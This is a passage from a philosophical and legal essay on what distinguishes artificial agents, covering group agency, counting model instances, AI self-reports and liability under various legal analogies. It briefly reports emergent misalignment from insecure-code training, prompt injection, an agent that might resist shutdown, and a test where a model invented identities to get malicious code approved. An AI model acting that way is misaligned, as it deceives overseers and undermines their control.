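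Most features proposed as distinctive of artificial agents are also found in something older. People tend to compare an artificial agent with a single human being, which makes it easy to find features that seem new. Having no body of its own, for example, distinguishes a chatbot from a person but not from a company.

### What organisations already share

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares AI systems with companies, courts, states and other organised groups. List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on both. He thinks some organisations literally meet this definition. Economists explain what a firm does by assuming that it rationally pursues profit, and List holds that we have provisional grounds for thinking something is real if our best explanations require it. He also suggests that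 such groups are a kind of AI, with people as the hardware.

List also points to formal results showing that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three engineers have to decide whether to close a bridge, and the rule is to close it if it is worn, busy and easy to avoid. Each engineer rejects one of these claims and accepts the other two, and no two engineers reject the same claim. Each claim then passes by two votes to one, so the committee closes the bridge, although no engineer believes that all three conditions hold. Human groups could make decisions like this long before computers existed.

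Organisations also act in many places at once, outlast all their original staff, take their purposes from founders and owners, and issue statements beginning with "we" without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. Artificial agents have similar features, which are therefore not distinctive when described this generally.

List draws one contrast between organisations and AI systems. An organisation is made up of people and cannot act unless some of them act, whereas people only cause an AI system to exist, and it may then run with little or no human input. This distinguishes a coding agent from a company, but not from a dog or a dishwasher, which don't have people as parts either.

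### Success without understanding

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that with language models "we have liberated agency from intelligence". They can act well, and learn to act better, without having to understand or reflect on anything. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so better. He says people had previously found agency that can learn only in nature, or imagined it in gods and spirits. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, extends the thesis to AI in general, which it describes as systems that solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

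Part of Floridi's explanation is that people rebuild a machine's surroundings to suit it, which he calls enveloping. A symposium in Syndicate on one of his books gives the example of a dishwasher, which cleans plates well because it works inside a closed box. Chess also suits a machine, because its rules determine every possible move and a program can use them to generate its own practice games. The rules of football, by contrast, only forbid some of the things players might do. Floridi expects AI to do best where people can make a task more like chess.

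The thesis is too broad to pass the test. The dishwasher, an ordinary tool, succeeds without intelligence, and a bacterium finds its way to sugar without understanding anything. The candidate has to be narrowed to success at a wide range of tasks that people can do only by understanding them, such as summarising a poem, repairing a program or proving a theorem. A pocket calculator does one or two such tasks, but no tool before language models did so many.

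The phrase "action without understanding" also fits these systems only if they do lack understanding. In 2023, Floridi argued that they do partly from their mistakes. ChatGPT gave a foolish answer when he asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and language models struggled with simple mathematics. That evidence is now out of date. By July 2026, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it.

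Floridi could explain some of this by enveloping. Mathematics is more like chess than football, because it has fixed rules for what counts as a proof and software can check each step. But the rules permit endless steps, and choosing the ones that lead to a result is much of what people mean by mathematical intelligence. If "without intelligence" means without the ability to work out new and difficult results, the description is false of the strongest current systems.

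Floridi's article also suggests two meanings that don't depend on mistakes. One is that language models have nothing to do with how brains work. That may be largely right, but a dishwasher also works differently from a person and still washes plates.

The other is that language models process the form of a text and not its meaning. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a model continues the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". The model combines its internal features for the two names into one for the athlete, retrieves features it associates with him, such as playing basketball, and carries these to the point where it predicts the next word. So it does more than match strings of letters. A defender of Floridi can still call this process formal, but a critic can reply that the firing of neurons is formal too.

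Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Striano notes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on the definition. Understanding can also mean an experience, like the one people have when a proof suddenly becomes clear. A system might lack this experience and still reason better than anyone, and no test of its reasoning would reveal the lack.

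In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier replies to Floridi that agency has not been separated from intelligence. In van Lier's view, a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who chooses the prompt, judges the result and asks for corrections. Van Lier applies the philosopher Sven Nyholm's term "collaborative agency", which describes cases where automated systems act under human supervision, and concludes that the real agent is the user and the model together. This agent has plenty of intelligence because the user does.

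Van Lier's description suited a chatbot in 2023, but it suits a coding agent less well. Sumner's reviewing instances did much of the checking that van Lier assigns to the user. Sumner still supervised the project, but his intelligence doesn't explain how those instances found a particular bug.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi's "agent" covers anything that affects its surroundings, even an earthquake. But that is only the starting point of the definition he and Sanders gave in 2004, and they added conditions meant to exclude earthquakes. She proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". Its nature, history and surroundings give it stable patterns of behaviour, but it can always depart from them. The philosopher Edmund Husserl called this "indeterminate determinability". For example, someone may know roughly how a friend will react to a cancelled train, but never exactly.

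Van Lier leaves open whether language models qualify. Their probabilities provide the pattern, and random choice among likely words provides the departures. But a loaded die also has a stable pattern and unpredictable results, even though it has no control over them. Her definition therefore also has to specify what makes a departure the agent's own doing. One of her questions, whether a model can choose not to respond, seems a good place to start.

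### Copying, pausing and rerunning

Engineers can copy a coding agent in the middle of a task, stop it for a month, restart it from the same point or edit the record of what it has done, which nobody can do to a human programmer. Bacteria copy themselves by dividing, and a company can open a second branch with the same manual, but the company can't duplicate the first branch's staff and everything they have learned.

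People can also copy ordinary software, so copying alone does not make artificial agents distinctive. A player can save a video game and reload it after a mistake, and people have always been able to copy spreadsheets. It is more distinctive for a system to find its own way around obstacles and also be copyable, complete with what it has learned so far.

Suppose a reviewer misses one bug in five. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss a given bug is 0.2³, or 0.008. If the three are copies with exactly the same blind spots, the chance remains 0.2. Real instances probably fall somewhere between, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggest. Agreement among a hundred instances is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent people, though it is hard to say how much weaker.

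### How many agents there are

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant called Claude improve her home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some consult another company's model, and a group of cheaper agents explores nearby networks, then disappears. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Before anyone can say which AI did it, they have to decide whether the original Claude and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

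Philosophers have asked a similar question about ordinary conversations. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes the things people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The prefix lets him discuss what they do without first settling whether they have minds. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he is looking for something that really processes the inputs and produces the outputs, persists through a conversation, has coherent beliefs and desires that are roughly the ones it appears to have, and forms a single system.

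The trained model fits this list poorly, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different settings. The hardware fits no better, because one reply may come from a computer in New York and the next from one in Texas, and a single processor may be handling many conversations at once.

That leaves the instance, which can move from one computer to another. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one click to the next even though computers around the world implement it. But some services change models partway through a conversation, as Codex can between requests. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before.

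The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that people who talk with a language model have no single, lasting conversation partner, and he calls the impression of one an illusion. As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, people persist through connected memories, beliefs and character, while successive steps of a conversation with a model share only a transcript and similar weights.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more than the transcript passes from step to step. When a model predicts a word, it draws on stored results from its processing of everything earlier. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at position 101 uses

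8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links: 8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier positions. Each link carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a reason to prefer the instance to the thread.

The figure proves less than it seems to, because anyone with the transcript and the same model can rebuild the stored results by running the model over the text again. The transcript and the weights therefore already determine those results, whereas a diary doesn't determine its author's memories. Birch can accept the 64,000 links and still say that nothing lasts except what he listed.

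The individual could also be the character, the stable personality that a model presents. When researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, the models also behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal states that correspond to personality traits. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that characters have a real basis inside the model. They propose two more ways to count individuals, either one for each character in each instance or one for each character across all of a model's instances.

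*This Is So Claude! (2026)* points out that users feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without knowing what an instance or a thread is. This gives some support for identifying Claude with the character, but people can also recognise an unfamiliar church as Gothic, and recognising a kind of thing doesn't show how many of them there are.

### A promise by one instance in a thousand

Suppose a thousand instances of the same model are running, and one that works for an online shop promises a customer a refund by Friday. Each way of counting agents gives a different answer about who made the promise.

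| If the agent is | the promise comes from | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| the model | what all thousand instances have in common | 999 instances know nothing about it, and many work for other firms |
| the hardware | one processor, or several in turn | by Friday they are busy with other conversations |
| the instance | one run of the model in one conversation | it may never run again once the customer leaves |
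| the thread | the conversation, even if the model changes | it lasts only if somebody continues it |
| the character | the assistant whose name the customer saw | it appears in many conversations, and only one contains the promise |

We can't rely on any of these to send the money. The customer gets her refund if the shop keeps a record of the promise and some instance, perhaps of a different model, has permission to act on it. The same is true when a human shop assistant promises a refund and then resigns, so the shop is a better model than the individual person for understanding how such a promise is kept.

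Some philosophers would say that nobody promised anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right, the customer had good reason to rely on the sentence she read, and someone still has to decide what happens on Friday.

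How to count artificial agents may simply depend on the purpose, a view that Beckmann and Butlin attribute to Jones and colleagues. An engineer repairing a fault from training can count one model, while a manager trying to find out who discarded a file needs to count instances. Arbel and colleagues want to influence what AI systems do, so they would count any stable unit with coherent goals of its own as one agent, which might be a single instance or a whole swarm.

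A person is the same individual for all these purposes. The woman who made the promise is also the one who remembers it, can keep it, and has the character that led her to make it. In an organisation, one department may make a promise and another pay for it, but each employee is still one person however one counts. An artificial agent has no smallest unit that stays the same however one counts. This is the strongest candidate for a distinctive feature of artificial agents, because it also explains why ordinary sentences about "the agent" so often need a second question about what the phrase refers to.

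### Goals that come from others

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Popa argues that an AI system can pursue a goal by itself but that the goal always belongs to people. Designers set the main goal, and the system at most forms sub-goals along the way. She describes software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. Popa says that the workings of the software cannot fully explain this, and that the explanation must also include its designers' wish for users to seek help.

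The source of a goal can explain an artificial agent's behaviour, but it can also explain a tool's. A smoke alarm goes off when someone burns toast because its designers preferred false alarms to missed fires. Companies also get their purposes from somebody else. These examples are enough to show that borrowed goals are not distinctive of artificial agents, even without considering persons.

People also often borrow goals. Children take over their parents' ambitions, and soldiers follow orders. List observes that parents strongly shape who their child becomes, yet the adult child is a separate agent, and her parents are not normally responsible for what she does. Similarly, having a designer does not by itself prevent a system from being a separate agent.

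Popa could reply that an adult can examine the goals she grew up with and abandon some of them, whereas a coding agent that refuses a request presumably does so by a standard its training supplied. But an adult's standard may also come from someone else, which weakens the reply. A woman may give up her parents' religion because of something a teacher said. She still differs from the agent in having years to make her goals fit together and, as defenders of the biological view insist, in having something of her own to lose.

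Popa's phrase "set by design" also overstates how much designers control. Arbel and colleagues say an AI system's goals come from training on text, further training with rewards, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and accumulated memories. No human fully controls or observes the result. For example, the models that learned to write insecure code turned malicious, although general malice was not part of the task. People supplied everything that went into that goal, but none of them had the goal themselves.

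A narrower feature may still be distinctive. Someone can completely replace an artificial agent's main task with one sentence, and can give a thousand instances of the same model a thousand different tasks at once, some of them opposed. Sumner did this on a small scale when he had some instances write code and others attack it. An employee also changes tasks on request, but she keeps goals of her own, such as getting home by six. A thermostat's target can be changed instantly, but only to another temperature, whereas a language model can be given nearly any task its user can describe.

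A language model may mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction, because its task reaches it as text, just like the files and web pages it reads while working. A programmer who found "delete all the tests" in a file would at least wonder who had written it and why. Engineers call attacks that exploit this characteristic weakness prompt injection.

### What systems write about themselves

Language models learned to write from people, so they can fluently describe themselves as tired, curious or afraid, whether or not these words apply to them.

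People also learn such words from others, but a child is in pain before she knows the word, and adults teach it to her when they see the scraped knee. A language model learns the word from millions of sentences written by people who had felt pain. Other things also produce unreliable self-descriptions. A doll can play a recording of "I'm hungry", but it always plays the same sentence. A company's staff can write that the company cares, but they know what they are doing. A language model composes new descriptions to suit each conversation, with no one choosing the words.

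*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models (2024)* suggests searching the internet for a model's exact phrases. If they don't appear there, the model is probably doing more than repeating its training text. But original words aren't necessarily sincere, since a novelist can write an original speech for a fictional character. The article proposes treating the model as playing a character who discusses its own consciousness.

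The loss of evidence is easy to state with Bayes' rule. After a system reports that it is conscious,

new odds that it is conscious = old odds × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not conscious).

A language model's claim to be conscious is weak evidence if the model would be almost as likely to make it without being conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has a 10% chance of toothache and would complain with probability 0.9 if she had it and 0.01 if she didn't. Her complaint multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the chance to about 91%. Now suppose that someone gives a language model a 10% chance of being conscious, and that it would claim to be conscious with probability 0.9 if it were and 0.8 if it weren't. Its claim multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises the chance to about 11%. A denial is equally weak evidence if developers have trained the model to deny being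 conscious.

The Daily Nous guest post *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* accordingly advises treating such claims skeptically when the system learned from human data. Looking inside the model may help, but not yet by much. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes researchers who applied a kind of lie detector to models' internal states. Models' claims to be conscious seemed sincere, and their denials seemed to be lies. The post acknowledges that this result could still come from human text. "I am conscious" is true of practically everyone who has written it, so a model might well learn to treat the sentence as true.

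Other self-reports are easier to check. If a coding agent writes that it ran the tests, its user can look at the log. The problem is worst when nobody can check independently, and the ambiguity of "I" adds to it. "I never delete files without asking" may accurately describe the character but be false of an instance that deleted some without asking yesterday.

Among systems that converse, this feature comes close to passing the test. It explains why they produce human-sounding accounts of themselves without being asked, and why those accounts are weaker evidence than the same words from a person. Artificial agents that don't converse, such as robot vacuum cleaners, give no such accounts.

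### Why the search is hard

The more kinds of system we count as artificial agents, the fewer features they all share, until they have little in common beyond the definition. Vacuum cleaners and recommendation programs don't describe themselves, for example, and nobody can give a self-driving car the task of writing a poem. It is therefore more useful to ask what is distinctive of language-model agents, or of vehicles, than of artificial agents in general.

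The systems also change faster than the literature. Floridi published his examples of failure in March 2023, and within about three years the strongest models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Van Lier's argument depends on how much a user has to supervise the system, which varies even between settings of the same product. A developer who adds a permanent memory to an assistant changes what an instance can promise without changing the model. Anyone who calls a feature distinctive should therefore say which systems have it, and when.

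How distinctive an agent seems depends just as much on what it is compared with. An agent that people can pause and copy looks extraordinary next to an animal, but looks like ordinary software next to a saved video game. Having goals supplied by others seems strange compared with a bacterium and ordinary compared with a company. The strongest candidates for what is distinctive were all combinations, such as flexible problem-solving together with copying. A determined critic can usually find each part of a combination somewhere else, but that is a good objection only if the parts explain as much separately as they do together. In the case of the three reviewers, they don't.

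Finally, Facal describes agency as plural and dependent on context, which fits the relational view of Timaite and Castelle. If this is right, "artificial agent" may be a family-resemblance term, with no one feature common to everything it covers. Fossa's argument could still hold, because it requires only that borrowed words hide differences that matter, and a difference can matter without being unique to artificial agents. For example, a user who asks three copies of the same reviewer to check her code needs to know that they may all miss the same bug, whether or not anything else has this fault.

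## Law and responsibility: what each borrowed category gets right and wrong

Few legal rules mention artificial agents, so when one causes a loss, lawyers and judges mostly compare it with something the law already has rules for, such as a tool, an employee, an animal, a company or a person. The comparison they choose largely determines who pays for the loss.

Suppose a dental practice uses a purchasing agent, a language model with access to the practice's order history and supplier accounts. The manager writes, "Get 200 boxes of the gloves we had last time." She means the nitrile gloves the dentists have worn for years. But last month, when nitrile gloves were scarce, the practice bought one small batch of latex gloves, and the agent takes "last time" to mean that order. It buys 200 boxes of latex gloves for $1,400, and the wholesaler doesn't accept returns. The wholesaler wants its money,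 and the practice wants to recover the cost from the vendor that sold it the agent. If nobody notices the mistake, a patient who is allergic to latex may also be injured.

### A tool or product

If the agent is a tool, the order is the manager's own, as if she had clicked the wrong button on a website, and the practice has to pay the wholesaler. Most US states have adopted a model law from 1999, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The drafters called such a program an "electronic agent", but explained in their comments that it is a tool with no will of its own. They added that later programs might act autonomously, and left that problem to the courts.

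The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake also treats the software as part of its owner's equipment. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but could not get a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

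Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and people often attribute his wording to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the website. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would hardly have helped the airline, because companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers.

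Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a milestone, but also an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. The case did not thoroughly test the airline's position, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and never produced the contract terms it relied on.

Rivers was right that a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website less than another. The comparison with a static page is less useful for deciding how careful a company must be. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he didn't need to specify what reasonable care would have involved. A company can't proofread a chatbot's answers in advance as it can a static page, so it needs other precautions, such as testing the chatbot with hundreds of questions about fares.

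By Rivers's reasoning, the practice should pay the wholesaler, who received a clear order. The practice's claim against the vendor is harder. Product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so it might help the allergic patient, but the practice would probably have to rely on its contract. The agent also may not have been defective. A hammer is defective if its head flies off, but the purchasing agent interpreted a vague sentence as a sensible person might have. Ordinary tools don't interpret instructions, so the rules for them don't help much in judging an interpretation.

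### An employee or legal agent

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under that person's control, as a lawyer does for a client. It includes rules about interpretation. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares AI agents with these human agents, drawing on agency law and on economists' work about what goes wrong when one person delegates a task to another. He uses the legal rules to identify problems and suggest solutions, but doesn't claim that they already apply to software. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the American rules, requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity.

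Under the Restatement, an agent must interpret the principal's wishes reasonably, and must sometimes ask what they are. If the practice had employed a human buyer and she had read the message reasonably, she would have acted within her authority and the practice would bear the loss. But if she should have noticed that the practice had bought nitrile gloves forty times and latex gloves once, she would have failed in her duty to the practice, which might claim the money from her. The wholesaler could probably still insist on payment from the practice, because it had let her order on its account.

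It is better to ask whether the agent's reading of the order was reasonable than whether the product was defective, and doing so also helps in deciding how to design the agent. When an order could mean either of two items and the wholesaler doesn't take returns, the agent should ask which one is meant. Kolt mentions proposals to train "humble" agents, which are uncertain about what their principal wants and so more likely to check.

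Agency law also draws attention to loyalty. Suppose the wholesaler pays the vendor a commission on latex gloves, and the vendor has set up the agent to favour those gloves. A human agent must not profit from her principal's purchases without the principal's permission. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies that build them do have interests. Someone who thinks of the agent as a tool might not think to check for a commission.

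The comparison with employees fails on discipline. A bonus for accurate orders only motivates someone who wants money, and "robots don't necessarily care about money", as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write in a passage Kolt quotes. Developers could try to build an agent that does. Matthew Oliver, another scholar Kolt quotes, objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve, since such an agent might have its own reasons for preferring one wholesaler. A bonus also addresses employers' worry that people won't try hard enough, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't do the task well.

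The practice can "dismiss" the agent by cancelling its subscription, which prevents further mistakes. But the threat of dismissal keeps an employee careful because she wants to keep her job. An agent that valued its continued existence might be more careful too, but Kolt warns that it would also have a reason to resist being shut down. Replacing the agent may not help much. A new employee has different habits, but a new agent that uses the same model may well read "last time" the same way.

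Reputation also works differently for software. A human buyer known for expensive mistakes will struggle to find another job, but when customers write bad reviews of a purchasing agent, the vendor loses sales. Money and reputation can therefore still encourage care, as long as the penalty falls on the company that can improve the software.

An artificial agent is in one respect easier to supervise than an employee, because it can record every step it takes and its developers can rerun the order with different wording to see what went wrong. Kolt points out that this supervision has limits, because agents can work too fast for people to follow, and the reasoning they write down may not be what produced their actions. The purchasing agent might also pass part of the job to another program. Under the Restatement, an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the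 principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach her.

Applying agency law too literally could make people less careful. A principal's liability for harm her agent causes depends partly on how much control she has over the agent. Oliver warns that companies could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. Kolt also worries about the rule that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. That seems fair for an agent sold specifically for dental supplies, but large developers might respond by leaving specialised agents to companies with fewer resources for safety.

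Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that purchasing agents misread one order in a thousand and each mistake costs $1,400, for an average loss of $1.40 per order. If checking an order takes $1 of the manager's time and catches three-quarters of the mistakes, checking saves $1.05 per order and is barely worth doing. The vendor could instead spend $50,000 on getting the agents to ask about ambiguous orders, which is 5 cents per order over a million orders. If this change catches as many mistakes as the manager would, the vendor should make it, and will have a much stronger reason to do so if it has to pay for the mistakes.

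### An animal

Under the traditional common law, the owner of a dog is liable for a bite if she knew the dog was prone to biting, and the keeper of a tiger is liable however careful she was. Nobody has to establish what the animal intended or whether it deserves blame. These rules suit artificial agents in one way, because they allow for something that acts by itself, sometimes unpredictably, without being answerable for what it does. If the practice kept using the agent after several wrong orders, it would be in a similar position to the owner of a dog with a history of biting.

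But a dog can't commit its owner to a $1,400 purchase, so these rules don't help with the wholesaler's claim. They might help the patient, but her claim would be against the practice, because a dog's owner is usually the person best placed to control it. The vendor can come close to changing the behaviour of all its purchasing agents overnight, whereas no company designed the dog or can do the same for its breed.

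Dogs and agents also differ in who knows about the danger. An owner learns about her own dog by living with it. But if the agent has misread "last time" for fifty other customers, the vendor may know this from its records while the practice does not.

In 2018, the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argued against comparing humanlike robots with animals. They accepted that the two share some features, but thought the comparison was misleading about both moral status and legal liability. These two issues are easy to confuse. The law protects dogs from cruelty because they can suffer, but a good argument for making the practice pay for harm its agent causes, as an owner pays for harm her dog causes, is not evidence that the agent can suffer.

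### A company

A company can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. List thinks some companies really are agents, but company law doesn't depend on whether he is right. If the purchasing agent had a similar status, the wholesaler could claim the $1,400 from the agent itself, but the agent would need its own money to pay.

In a resolution on robots, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider several options for dealing with damage caused by robots. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars. A fund could pay for damage that no insurance covered, and those who contributed to it might have their own liability limited in return. A public register could show anyone dealing with a robot which fund covered it. The last option, for the long run, was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible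 for making good the damage they caused.

This was a suggestion for study, and for the time being the same resolution placed responsibility on "a human and not a robot". Many experts protested against electronic personhood in an open letter in 2018. In an October 2020 resolution on AI liability, the Parliament said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

Comparing an agent to a company has some advantages, since a company needs no mind or body and can act in many places at once. But a fine influences a company because its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. The purchasing agent has no shareholders or managers. If its fund held only $1,000, the wholesaler would be $400 short, while the vendor might owe nothing more because it had paid into the fund. Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall, but it would work equally well if the agent were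 not a legal person.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to the most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", whether it is modelled on the personhood of a human being or of a company. They want human beings to stay in control, and they think the "swarm-like nature" of these systems weakens the case for personhood. That nature would also complicate a register. If the vendor runs a thousand instances of the agent, someone has to decide whether they share one fund or have one each, and the decision could affect the wholesaler's chances of being paid.

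### A person

The agent read the message and chose the latex gloves. If it were a person in the full sense, it would be the obvious one to blame. Dai (2024) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that thinking of agents this way leaves nobody to hold accountable.

Dai distinguishes two views of agency. On List's view, which she calls mechanistic, anything that represents the world and acts on goals is an agent. On the volitional view, which she takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent has purposes of its own and chooses partly with an eye to what kind of person it wants to become. Taylor says that a computer is "calculating the payroll" only because people use it for that. If someone ran the same program to calculate pi, the computer would be calculating pi. Dai concludes that AI systems are not agents on the volitional view, because people supply their purposes.

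Language models may be agents on the mechanistic view, but that isn't enough to make them responsible. Dai uses three conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit. A responsible agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Dai doubts that language models have enough control, because writing that one action is better than another is not the same as doing it. This was a fair point about chatbots, but the purchasing agent places the order itself.

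Her other objection is stronger. Holding someone responsible means doing something to them, such as imposing a penalty, to change how they act in future. Developers can retrain a model, but they first have to decide how it should have behaved, and they can't leave that decision to the model. Retraining also doesn't recover the money the practice lost.

If only the agent must answer for the gloves, then in practice no one will. Kolt reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in 1996 as using the computer as a scapegoat. A law that California passed in 2025 bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that state representative Adrielle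 Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

Courts have also refused to treat machines as persons for other purposes. In March 2025, a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his machine as the sole author of a picture. None of these measures depends on whether AI systems can act. Even if the vendor persuaded a Californian court that its agent chose the gloves entirely by itself, this would not excuse the vendor.

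*A Criminology of Machines* distinguishes crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. One example it gives of a crime by AI is a program that bought illegal goods online. Swiss artists had given the program $100 a week in Bitcoin to spend on random items from a hidden online market, and one week it bought ecstasy. The police seized the purchases, later returned everything except the drugs, and charged nobody. "By AI" seems a poor description of this case, because the program chose at random, without any goal of buying drugs, and the artists had picked a market where drugs were on sale.

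### People and software together

Another approach treats the people and the software as acting together. In 2018, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that self-driving cars and military robots have quite sophisticated agency but do not act on their own. People start, supervise and manage what they do, so he called this collaborative agency. He concluded that harms for which nobody is responsible were less of a worry than many ethicists thought.

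This fits the glove order if the manager sent the message and could see the basket before the agent paid. It fits less well if the agent responded to a stock alert at three in the morning. The manager had still set up the arrangement, but calling the purchase a collaboration would exaggerate her part in it.

Johnson and Verdicchio's idea of triadic agency (2019) also includes the designers. They argue that users and designers contribute intentions, while the artefact only helps cause the outcome. Their example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and lowered a car's emissions during them. The software was essential to the fraud, but only people intended to deceive. In the dental practice, the manager wanted gloves, the designers decided how the agent should handle unclear orders, and the software made the purchase.

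But nobody intended to buy latex gloves, whereas people at Volkswagen did intend the fraud. The triad is useful for identifying who contributed to the mistake, but not for deciding how to divide the $1,400. For that, the practice and the vendor would need something like Kolt's test of who could have prevented the mistake.

In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans proposed a broader comparison, describing large AI models as cultural and social technologies, more like writing, markets and bureaucracies than like individual minds. Such technologies let people use information that many others have gathered. Someone harmed by a bad bureaucratic decision can complain about the official, but she can also ask who wrote the rules and whether they were sensible.

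Dai recommends asking similar questions about AI. She treats an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims settle what it should do. Critics can then ask who took part and whether the process was fair. The vendor had to decide how often the agent should interrupt its users with questions. Fewer interruptions make the product more pleasant to use but cause more wrong orders, and the customers who pay for those orders may have had no say. Asking these questions is more useful for setting a standard for millions of purchases than for settling one dispute about gloves. Dai also wants people to judge systems by the standards of their particular job, as we judge a doctor accused of malpractice by medical standards and not by whether she is a good person.

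### Whether a legal category has to be accurate

Lawyers may reply that none of these comparisons needs to be accurate. Since the thirteenth century they have described a corporation as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. Fourie cites the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who holds that companies have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, sometimes because a law requires people to treat them that way. Judges need rules they can apply and businesses can plan around, and a fiction can provide these. For example, a court could decide whether the glove order was reasonable without determining whether the agent believed anything.

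Fourie's typology allows for such fictions by separating legal from moral agency. Fourie calls three of its eight combinations conventional, including the legal agency of companies, and three contested, including the moral responsibility of nations. The other two, which Fourie calls controversial, are the legal and the moral agency of individual non-humans, such as animals and AI systems.

He also distinguishes legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create them by one's own actions. A newborn can own a house but can't sell it. The purchasing agent is almost the reverse. It owns and owes nothing itself, but its actions can leave the practice with a debt, so neither "person" nor "thing" describes it very well.

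Fourie thinks that legislators might one day consider legal agency for very capable systems whose actions nobody can trace to a particular human decision. He has in mind incidents like one in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities during a security test to get malicious code approved. He says legal agency would add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, never replace it, and he leaves open what penalties would mean for such a system. The glove order gives no reason to consider legal agency, since the manager's and vendor's decisions explain it well enough.

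The defence of legal fictions is convincing about compensation. A legislature can require the practice, the vendor or an insurance fund to pay the wholesaler, whatever the agent really is. The defence is less convincing about preventing the next mistake, because declaring that the agent owes $1,400 doesn't make it care about the debt. Treating a company as a person does little harm to deterrence, because real people lose money when a court fines the company.

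Safety rules can fail for the same reason. Requiring a second buyer to approve every purchase over $1,000 is a sensible precaution with human buyers, but two instances of one model may miss the same mistakes, even if the law counts them as two people.

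## Ways to describe artificial agents that keep the differences in view

To prevent an artificial agent's next mistake, people need a description that supports the right inferences, and a 2026 case shows how much can depend on a single word.

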